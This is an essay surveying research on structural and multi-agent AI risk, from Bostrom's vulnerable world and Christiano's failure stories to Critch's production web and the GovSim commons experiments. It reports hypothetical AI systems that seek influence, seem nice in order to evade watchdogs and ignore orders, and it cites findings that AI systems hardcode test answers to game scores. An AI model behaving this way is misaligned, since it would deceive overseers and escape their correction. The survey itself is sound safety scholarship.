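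Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection. He suggested giving the balls different textures as clues to their colours, and tying some together so that drawing one pulls out others. He also allowed a vulnerability to close when somebody invents an affordable defence, so the paper, unlike the simple urn, does not treat defence as fixed. Mapping the black balls has its own drawback, because the map would also help anyone looking for one. Szilard had the same problem when he tried to warn his colleagues.

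David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that connections between inventions can be dangerous even if every ball is white or grey. If a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails with probability Fᵢ independently of the others, the probability that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If a hundred components each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Real failures are also often linked. Car makers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but all their metallic paint suppliers depended on pigments from a single factory, which closed after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Preventive policing would do nothing about this kind of danger. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient. He accepts that his hypothesis would fail if such technologies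 outpaced the trend towards efficiency.

### A hypothesis without a deadline

Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", so another safe century would not refute it. Manheim argues that even proving that no single invention is a black ball would not refute the formal version, because inventions that are harmless on their own could together make civilisation vulnerable.

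Hanson (2018) responded to the working paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He acknowledged that Bostrom had not claimed that our world is vulnerable. But many people in technology were claiming that it was becoming easier for small groups to do great harm with guns, germs or computers, and Hanson had not seen a data series that showed this for any of the three. He also warned that reasoning from very unlikely extreme cases can produce bad policy, as it can in law.

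Bostrom could reasonably reply that he was offering concepts, not a forecast, but that reply weakens the case for action. If the reason to build stronger institutions is proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and nobody can estimate that probability, nobody knows how strong the reason is. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) sensibly suggests that before acting on a speculative danger of this kind, people should be confident of a lower bound on its probability and compare it with other dangers that look at least as serious. Researchers can meet this standard more easily for a specific vulnerability, for example by measuring whether it is becoming cheaper to make a dangerous germ than to stop one.

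### AI as a black ball

In a note, Bostrom gave a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world case of type 2a, citing the 2013 race model. His typology is useful for classifying any future AI accident by whether the developer would have launched the system without rivals. If it would have, the accident is type 0, and better technical knowledge might have prevented it. If it launched only because of its rivals, the accident is type 2a, and better knowledge alone might not have been enough. Classifying the race as type 2a places it among what other scholars were beginning to call structural risks.

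AI could also open other vulnerabilities. Bostrom noted that advances in AI, sensors and drones were threatening to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. Advanced AI could help people develop new weapons, a risk that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions but sets aside. As Nielsen's argument implies, solving intent alignment would not remove this risk, since an aligned system could still serve a member of the apocalyptic residual. If AI made research ten times faster, humanity would draw from the urn ten times faster. Researchers might develop defences faster too, but governments might not negotiate any faster.

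AI is part of the remedy too, since it would make mass surveillance affordable. Bostrom considered what might happen if a ruler also had an AI police force that could suppress any revolt and robots that could replace human workers. Today, a ruler who kills much of the population usually causes uprisings and wrecks the economy, and these machines would remove both restraints. Bostrom expected the motive for such killing to weaken as well, because the ruler would already be secure and could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost. But the population would depend on the ruler's goodwill, because it could no longer rebel or exert pressure by refusing to work.

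## Accidents, misuse and structure in the scholarship of 2019

By early 2019, people who wrote about the dangers of AI usually divided them into accidents and misuse. Misuse means using AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, an AI system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits somebody. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had made accidents a separate research topic and traced them to poor design.

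Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse misses a great deal. Their short article appeared in February on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They pointed out that talk of accidents and misuse tends to look only at the last step before the harm, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Remedies such as ethical guidelines, punishment for culprits and more reliable algorithms then apply to that step too. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and people could intervene earlier in it.

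Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, meaning attention to how AI shapes people's environment and incentives, and how these shape AI in turn. They opened with the example of the First World War. European armies mobilised by rail, and because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which governments were mostly acting defensively into a very large war. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. The two acknowledged that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the idea without proving it.

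### Changing one agent

People who think about misuse ask what would have happened if a malicious person had had other motives or less access, and people who think about accidents ask whether a more patient or competent engineer would have prevented the harm. In both cases, changing one agent could make the harm much less likely. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations such a change would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow off.

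The 2013 race model passes this test fairly well. With two teams and e = µ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team alone switched to total safety, the other would win 87.5% of the time, and the risk would fall only to about 44%. If both switched, the risk would fall to zero.

Other cases fit less well. If thousands of people want to destroy civilisation and any of them could do it, reforming one of them changes almost nothing, yet any disaster they caused would clearly be misuse. And in the earlier example of two companies that both skip their safety tests, one company could cut the expected loss from accidents from 6 to 3 by testing, but it doesn't because it would lose more than it gained if it were the only one to test.

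The test therefore conflates two ideas. One agent's behaviour may make little difference because others would do the same harm anyway, or incentives may push every agent towards harmful behaviour. These problems need different remedies, because locking up dangerous materials helps when many people could do harm, but when companies are in a race, someone has to change their incentives.

### Two directions of influence

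AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example resembles Bostrom's safe first strike. If AI helped a state find and destroy its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A resulting war might not involve any AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought it was not yet clear how plausible this was.

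Structure can also change what people do with AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

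The crash is a good example of bad incentives, but it doesn't pass the one-agent test, because a single engineer who insisted on keeping the brake enabled might well have saved the victim's life. The article's point holds for the wider risk of such crashes, since other engineers under the same pressure might also have disabled the brake.

Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country if they are competent and have enough money, but no authority can do so between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by fighting at machine speed. If the adversaries reason in the same way, each side will stay cautious only as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

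Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion because many of them study how wars, segregation and climate change come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They also wanted work on shared norms and institutions to begin while things were still calm. They ended with some hope, since rivals who see that they share a risk can also gain by dealing with it together. Their examples of success were the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They added that such successes may last only "for a while", and the United States had left the missile treaty in 2002.

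The article covers risk in general, including monopolies, unemployment and privacy as well as nuclear war. It makes no claim about human extinction, so a reader can accept all of it without becoming a structural pessimist.

### Christiano's two failures

About five weeks later, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described what he considered the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". He thought catastrophe probably wouldn't follow the usual picture, in which a malicious AI system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He instead imagined a world that uses AI nearly everywhere, though he expected something closer to the usual picture if progress were very fast.

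**Getting what we measure.** Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and soon. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether each attempt helped. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goal.

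Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported burglaries. Better patrols would cut reports by 10%, and a reporting form that takes three hours to fill in would cut them by 40%. A system scored on reports will choose the form. Christiano expected similar things to happen throughout society. Companies would increasingly pursue profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and investors would have advisers who merely made them feel that their money was having an effect.

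For a while people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually correcting the measures would become too complicated for people, so they would give that work to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. People might never all agree at any one time that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for some time. Some states might try to stop, but they would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Humans would end up with little influence over the future, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

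**Influence-seeking patterns.** Training an AI system means searching through a very large number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own purposes will also score well, because doing its job is a good way to get influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. It might be common because many different goals make influence useful, while the goal the developers intended is much more specific. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

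Once it appeared, it would be hard to remove. If people gave more influence to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best strategy for getting influence. People would need automated watchdogs to examine systems cleverer than themselves, and the watchdogs could have the same problem. A small advantage would be enough if nothing held these systems back. If they began with a thousandth of all influence, and their influence relative to everyone else's grew by 5% a year, they would have half of it after about 142 years. (These figures are invented, and AI systems might spread much faster.)

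Influence-seeking systems would mostly behave well at first, because being useful would gain them influence. That would change once society depended on them so much that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, which Christiano called "going out with a bang". It could also happen quietly, for example if a general gave an order and found that the automated army ignored it.

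Some evidence supports the first step of this story, that AI systems will pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the answers to particular tests into a program instead of making the program work, though it describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent. These findings are much weaker evidence that police forces and parliaments would fail to notice and correct such behaviour.

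*What failure looks like* is a story of failed alignment, though it appeals to structural thinkers, especially in its first half, because it has no villain or single fatal mistake and competition punishes any state that stops. If AI systems tried to do what their owners wanted, the investor's adviser would tell her the truth and the general's army would obey him. Competition keeps people in the story going, but the alignment failure explains most of why it ends so badly. Without that failure, one would need another reason to expect disaster, such as owners who want to manipulate their customers or defeat their rivals. Hanson doubted the story for a different reason, which concerned how principal-agent problems work.

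### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In a September 2020 article, also hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe connected structural risk to a disagreement about what advanced AI will be like. He distinguished three perspectives.

| Perspective | What it expects | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One or a few AI agents far more capable than people | Loss of control to a machine, and developers who cut corners in a race to build it |
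| AI ecology | A great variety of AI agents, services and companies, as in Hanson's em economy or Eric Drexler's picture of many narrow AI services | Humans losing their economic place without any single takeover |
| General-purpose technology | Something like steam power or electricity, which changes most of the economy | Shifts in military power, wages, surveillance and the structure of markets |

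Dafoe thought that most people with the superintelligence perspective see risk in terms of accidents and misuse, and that the other two perspectives, especially the last, make structural risks easier to see. His example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on the negligence or malice of one person or group, or to identify one moment when somebody could have prevented them.

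The perspectives also suggest different ways to help. If superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and suddenly, it makes sense to focus on the few groups that might build it. If the risk is spread over many situations, the world needs people who understand nuclear strategy, competition law and many other fields. Dafoe recommended a varied portfolio of work.

Dafoe conceded that people worried about extinction often prefer the superintelligence perspective, probably because it offers concrete ways for humanity to lose all its power. The other perspectives often identify risk factors, which raise the chance of a catastrophe indirectly. He argued that a risk factor can be just as important, since policies against smoking may do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy. That is true if the link to catastrophe is as strong as the one between smoking and cancer, but nobody has shown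 a link anywhere near that strong between existential catastrophe and some of his examples, such as political polarisation caused by social media.

A reader of the article objected that competition often makes products safer, because customers will pay for safe cars and safe baby products. Dafoe answered that he meant safety that gives no competitive advantage. This makes the claim that competition erodes safety almost true by definition, but leaves open how much of the safety we need from AI gives no such advantage. Companies usually gain an advantage from protecting their buyers, but often not from protecting everyone else.

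### A perspective or a category

The word "structural" soon acquired several meanings, which Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to separate in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They argued that structure is above all a perspective one can apply to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can still ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how far better incentives would reduce it.

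They also described two narrower categories, which match the two directions of influence in the 2019 article.

- AI risks with structural causes include the Uber crash, the careless spread of models that other people then misuse, and the first half of Christiano's story. The Uber crash is also partly an accident. Christiano's story, they thought, could happen without any malice or incompetence.
- "Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI are dangers in which the final harm need not involve AI at all. A nuclear war that began because AI had exposed a state's missiles would belong here, and so would an attack with a germ that AI had helped scientists to develop sooner.

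Clarke later doubted that even this much classification was useful. In a reply to a critic, Clarke wrote that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk structural if it is mostly due to incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. The Uber crash is hard to classify this way because the engineers were under pressure and also made a bad decision.

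### Who is to blame for an accident

The AI researcher David Krueger had the opposite objection to the division. He wanted people to talk more about structure and stop treating accidents and misuse as the only two options. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thought that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. In his view, hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

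The law makes finer distinctions, and Krueger included a version of them in his post. Here they are for an imaginary company whose AI system causes a national blackout.

| Legal notion | What the company wanted or knew |
|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the blackout |
| Oblique intent | It wanted something else, but knew the blackout would follow |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a chance of a blackout and went ahead |
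| Negligence | It didn't know, but should have |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know |

Krueger expected AI developers to be mostly reckless or negligent, and a choice between "accident" and "misuse" obscures this. But the legal scale of culpability covers only one party's aims and knowledge. It can't replace the structural perspective because it leaves out whether a rival would have caused the same blackout a month later.

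Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" does assign blame when it refers to a product. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX were accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded much more like saying that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

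Others defended the distinction as useful for beginners. Steven Byrnes reported that when many people hear that AI might kill everyone, they assume somebody must have told it to, even after he repeatedly explains that he means something else. So he wanted a word for disasters the designers never wanted. But he agreed that accidents and misuse don't cover everything. If two countries each told an AI system to win a war and the fighting killed all humans, he would not necessarily call it misuse by either side, and the systems would have been doing what their designers asked.

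Shah and Krueger were partly arguing about what a word means. In practice, blaming a company matters if it changes what the next company does. Blame can do that if it leads to lawsuits and lost customers, as it did for Boeing, but not if the disaster leaves nobody to sue.

### What later taxonomies did with structure

The division of AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risks spread quickly. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal article about the EU's AI law, used it and cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe. *How could AI governance go wrong?*, a talk from the same year, illustrated the three categories with paper clips, malicious men and nuclear war. Some overviews from 2023 made AI races a separate category.

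In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) added harmful feedback loops to Clarke's two categories. Before the First World War, he writes, all parties considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable, but once one side had used it, the others did too. New capabilities and old rivalries can drive each other in this way, an interaction that a list of separate causes would leave out. Kilian admits that it is often hard to tell which came first. His definition covers nearly every dynamic that arises from developing and deploying AI in society, so it is hard to think of an AI risk entirely outside it.

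International reports preferred the word "systemic". According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the first full international report on AI safety put labour markets, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright under this heading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* again divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and notes that they can overlap. These systemic risks are mostly effects of AI on society, and they do not include competitive pressure on developers, which the structural case needs most. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) had a better place for this pressure, because it separated risks from "cross-cutting risk factors" that contribute to several risks. This distinction is close to Clarke and Whittlestone's view of structure as a perspective.

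Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) kept the old term, "structural risks", in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote. They identified misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and stressed that these overlap and do not cover everything. They defined structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". This is a stricter form of the 2019 test, and it excludes the Uber crash, which somebody could have prevented by switching one safety control back on.

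Shah and colleagues then left structural risks out of the paper's scope, because each often needs its own remedy and many need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. They added that technical work can still help, because a regulator can demand more of AI systems if developers know how to train them to meet vague standards. This scope is reasonable for a technical paper, but it leaves the work on norms and institutions to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, likewise concentrated on the two dangers in their title and discussed social factors at the end, though they called good governance especially important.

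*What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this focus to a mistake by the economist William Stanley Jevons. He worried that Britain would run out of coal, so he did not explore what would happen if the country kept burning more and more. A world that avoids misuse and misalignment might likewise face problems that nobody had studied.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) examines the same kind of pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw at Uber. It draws on three technological disasters to argue that an AI company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. If this is correct, red-teaming and model evaluations offer less protection than they seem. But three disasters are a small sample, and studying only disasters can't show how many organisations had the same habits but never failed.

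Other writers narrowed the third category to interactions between AI systems. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) summarised Google DeepMind's structural risks as those that arise when AI agents interact and no single system is at fault, leaving out the people and organisations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) classifies such dangers, including herding, echo chambers and imbalances of power between groups of agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that some of these dangers don't occur when agents act alone, so tests of single agents can't predict them.

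This version is easier to test than the original, because researchers can put agents together and watch what they do. Everyday use had provided little evidence by March 2026, when *How are AI agents used?* (2026) judged that structural risks from agents were mostly theoretical. The paper was concerned that agents with similar training may make the same mistakes at the same time, faster than the people they replace.

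*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, included multi-agent risks as a separate category. One expert suspected that they could be a key way people lose control, as millions of agents produced behaviour nobody had foreseen. Another thought they were more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own. If the second expert is right, ranking multi-agent risks against misuse or loss of control will understate their importance, because much of the harm they cause will count under those headings.

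## Failures that no single agent causes, from 2020

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had invited social scientists and historians into the discussion of AI risk, and Critch and Krueger wanted computer scientists to work on the same kind of problem. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which describes 29 directions for technical research and considers how each might make human extinction more or less likely.

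They define an AI system unusually broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units, regardless of who built the units or whether they cooperate, so a whole economy of competing programs can count as one system. They call a system prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop the change, even if they all agreed that they should. A system could be prepotent without being superintelligent, just as a virus can kill a far more complex animal by multiplying faster than the animal's immune system can respond.

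Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent system would probably be fatal unless people had taken great care to make it safe. Humans need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work in space and under the sea. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would most likely be uninhabitable. But people would build such a system to be useful to somebody, rather than pick it at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort developers put into safety.

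### Four kinds of delegation

ARCHES classifies cases of people delegating tasks to AI systems by the number of people and the number of systems. The following examples use an imaginary shop.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One human | Single/single: the owner has a system run her shop | Single/multi: she has one system buy stock, another set prices and a third arrange deliveries |
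| Several humans | Multi/single: three owners share a system and disagree about what it should do | Multi/multi: rival shops have their own systems, which compete and trade with one another |

Critch and Krueger counted an institution as one human if its members were sufficiently united, but left it to later research to determine when that is the case.

Most technical work on catastrophic risk had addressed the single/single case, which is roughly the alignment problem. Critch and Krueger called it the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI into society, but they didn't expect the world to stay in that case for long. Once one person can successfully delegate to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may quarrel about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies for profit, and other laboratories will try to build their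 own. Success in the single/single case therefore soon leads to the multi/multi case, where each system has to deal with people and machines that its designers did not plan for.

Good research can do harm in this way. A breakthrough in single/single delegation should help the researchers who study the harder cases. But if companies release products based on it first, many powerful systems will be interacting before anyone understands the consequences. The breakthrough could also intensify a race by making developers more willing to deploy their systems.

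Critch and Krueger gave evidence both for and against the idea that people would cope. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but competing trading programs produced the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. They did not say which precedent was the better guide. They claimed only that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world urgently needs solutions. Even in their own agenda, 12 of the 29 directions are about single/single delegation and only four are about multi/multi.

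One of their proposals applies directly to races. Two institutes that distrust each other could each give the other some control over how it uses a new AI technology, perhaps including the power to shut it down. This should lower what the 2013 race model calls enmity, because the losing team keeps some say over the winner's system. The drawback is that anyone who can shut down a system that society depends on can also threaten to do so.

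### A field for studying cooperation

Six months later, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a new field with some of the same concerns, though the paper discussed catastrophe much less. It defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe's co-authors all worked at DeepMind.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020) distinguished vertical coordination problems, in which a machine should serve one clear principal, from horizontal ones, in which the preferences of several principals matter. It left alignment, a vertical problem, largely to other researchers and took the agents' preferences as given. It described four capabilities that cooperation requires and illustrated them with self-driving cars.

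- **Understanding.** A car should realise that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have noticed it.
- **Communication.** It should be able to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.
- **Commitment.** If one car wants to cross several lanes, another may let it in only if it commits to moving on instead of staying in that lane.
- **Institutions.** A well-designed congestion charge could make drivers as a group better off.

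Governments need the same capabilities to prepare for a pandemic. They have to agree on how to divide the costs fairly, report outbreaks honestly, and keep their promises to share supplies even when their own citizens are frightened.

Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI research had concentrated too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In these games one side can gain only what the other loses, so players can't learn to cooperate. If two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, 144 different games are possible, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. When papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning cited multi-agent work, about 10–15% of those citations were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

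Better cooperation can harm others. Companies' pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without explicitly communicating, and an agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that large, widespread gains in cooperative skill tend to be beneficial overall. One of their reasons was that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train. They admitted that this argument works best when coercion only transfers wealth. It is much less reassuring about weapons, because two states that both improve their arsenals may stay level but will lose far more if deterrence fails.

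### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post with several stories of human extinction from AI in which no single person or machine is the cause. A RAAP is a process in a multi-agent system that tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out its steps.

His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. If you wanted to keep one of them away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

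Critch thought something similar may be true of AI. Aligning or shutting down a particular system or company may not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. It is doubtful that it would be harder, because companies can't change course together as easily as friends can. Friends stay together because they enjoy each other's company, and they can change their plans in a minute, but companies follow one another because those that don't may go out of business, and nobody can talk to all of them at once.

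### The production web

Critch's main story begins when AI researchers publish a new algorithm and technology companies use it to build software that helps managers. The software turns out to be able to do nearly all of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to almost every industry.

Highly automated companies in mining, construction and similar industries then start trading mostly with one another. Together with robotic factories that can make almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Software and robots replace the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because the test under competition law is whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' worried board members can't tell whether the companies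 are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch tells this story in three versions.

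| Version | What companies automate first | How governments lose track |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, management first | Managers' jobs, then engineers' | Companies abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies, which leave no useful paper trail |
| 1b, engineering first | Engineers' jobs, then managers' | As in 1a |
| 1c, banks adapt | Managers' jobs | Banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind |

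In all three versions, automation increases, human control shrinks, and humans eventually die out. In version 1c, the banks keep up and the regulators try harder, but that only changes which institution fails and when.

Critch explains this robustness by describing competitive pressure as a control loop. A thermostat keeps a room warm by switching on the heating whenever the temperature drops, whatever the cause. Similarly, competition keeps production getting faster because anyone who is slow, whether a manager, an engineer or a bank, loses business.

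Companies that refuse to automate would lose ground as Bostrom's hobbyists do, but how quickly depends on how strong the competition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred companies start at the same size, half refuse to automate, and the other half grow by 10% a year relative to them. After 25 years, the automated companies would have about 92% of all sales. If a tax or a rule cut their advantage to 1% a year, they would have about 56%.

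These two ways of changing the outcome roughly match the two kinds of intervention Critch recommended. One is to make sure that all the agents have strong enough preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. He considered them complementary and arguably both necessary, but said more work was needed to establish what level of pressure is tolerable.

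The post also contains faster stories. In one, automated organisations that earn a new digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories in their second year. In another, two countries use AI to detect attacks and to retaliate with everything they have, and one country's system malfunctions. The result is much the same whether the system retaliates by itself or misinforms the people who would order the retaliation. More reliable detectors would make this war less likely, but so would a relationship in which the countries did not rely on threatening each other with annihilation.

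The three versions explain well what a RAAP is, but they are not evidence that a real economy would behave like one, since an author can give any number of stories the same ending. One reader, who thought the post was among the most important ever written on the subject, was not convinced that companies would always make the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

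Like Christiano's stories of 2019, the production web relies on a technical failure. Each company's objectives are a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business in the software's early days. Software aligned with the board's wishes would give worried board members honest answers. Another reader thought that most of the problem concerns agents and their goals, called the post a distraction, and said that Christiano had expressed a similar opinion.

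### The forerunners that Critch named

Critch listed earlier work that he considered examples of successful agent-agnostic thinking about existential risk from AI.

- He described the race to the bottom in the 2013 model as a RAAP, because any company that tries to keep its safety standards falls behind.
- Alexander's "ascended economy" is the closest to the production web, since it is also a network of companies that operates without humans.
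- Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* is about how societies get stuck. For Critch, being stuck means that a process is robust against attempts to end it.
- Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk is a fairly agent-agnostic idea, but he thought they paid little attention to the control loops that keep a process going.

He also included part of Dafoe's governance agenda, a passage from ARCHES about automation, and a piece by AI Impacts in which a businessman and his AI system both get what they want at the expense of everyone else. He mentioned *Meditations on Moloch* separately because its connection to AI is less direct. Some RAAPs are good, and he endorsed a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for a market in which private regulators compete to control AI risks.

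The list shows that at least one contributor saw these works as related by 2021, so the connection isn't only something historians drew later. It doesn't show that each work influenced the next. It also omits Bostrom's argument about hobbyists, which uses much the same mechanism and is older than the writing on AI catastrophe that Critch listed.

Critch worried that the people who thought technically about existential risk hardly overlapped with the many AI researchers who studied how groups of agents behave. He considered *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* an important exception and hoped for more collaborations like it.

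### AI agents sharing a lake

Large language models have since made it easy to observe several AI agents in a shared environment. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running on the same model, share a resource for up to 12 simulated months.

In the main scenario, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, which then become public. They can talk before the next month begins. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses. The other two scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

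Five agents can each safely catch 10 tons of fish a month, or 120 tons a year. If each tries to catch 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 after the first month and to 40 after the second, which isn't enough for all five to catch 12 tons in the third. If the agents empty the lake immediately, they get an average of 20 tons each.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each scenario. Only these models kept a resource going for the full year in at least one run.

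| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

Eight other models in the main results never made the resource last the year, and most used it up in the first month or soon after. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

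Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. Structural pessimists expect failure even among parties who fully understand the situation, so collapses caused by a lack of competence are weak evidence for their view. If anything, the stronger models' better scores suggest that this particular problem shrinks as AI improves.

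Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and most of what they said was negotiation. They also survived significantly longer when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that prompt also told each agent the exact amount above which the resource would shrink, so the improvement may have come as much from having that number as from moral reasoning.

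Another test comes closer to the structural worry. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing, and then a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others. The newcomer was supposed to act selfishly, so in that sense it was aligned. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs in 15, which could easily be chance. But average survival also fell, from 9.3 months to 6.6, and the average total per agent fell by nearly half, from 66.0 to 34.8.

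The newcomer didn't always ruin things. In one run it took a large catch in its first month, but took less from then on after the other four talked to it. This resembles the friends on their way to the restaurant, except that here the robust process was a good one.

Later researchers have studied what might help such groups. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which also uses a GovSim commons, cites studies from 2025 and 2026 on elected leaders, reputation and sanctions among AI agents. These questions are better for the structural case because it has depended since Bostrom's early papers on whether anyone can enforce a limit.

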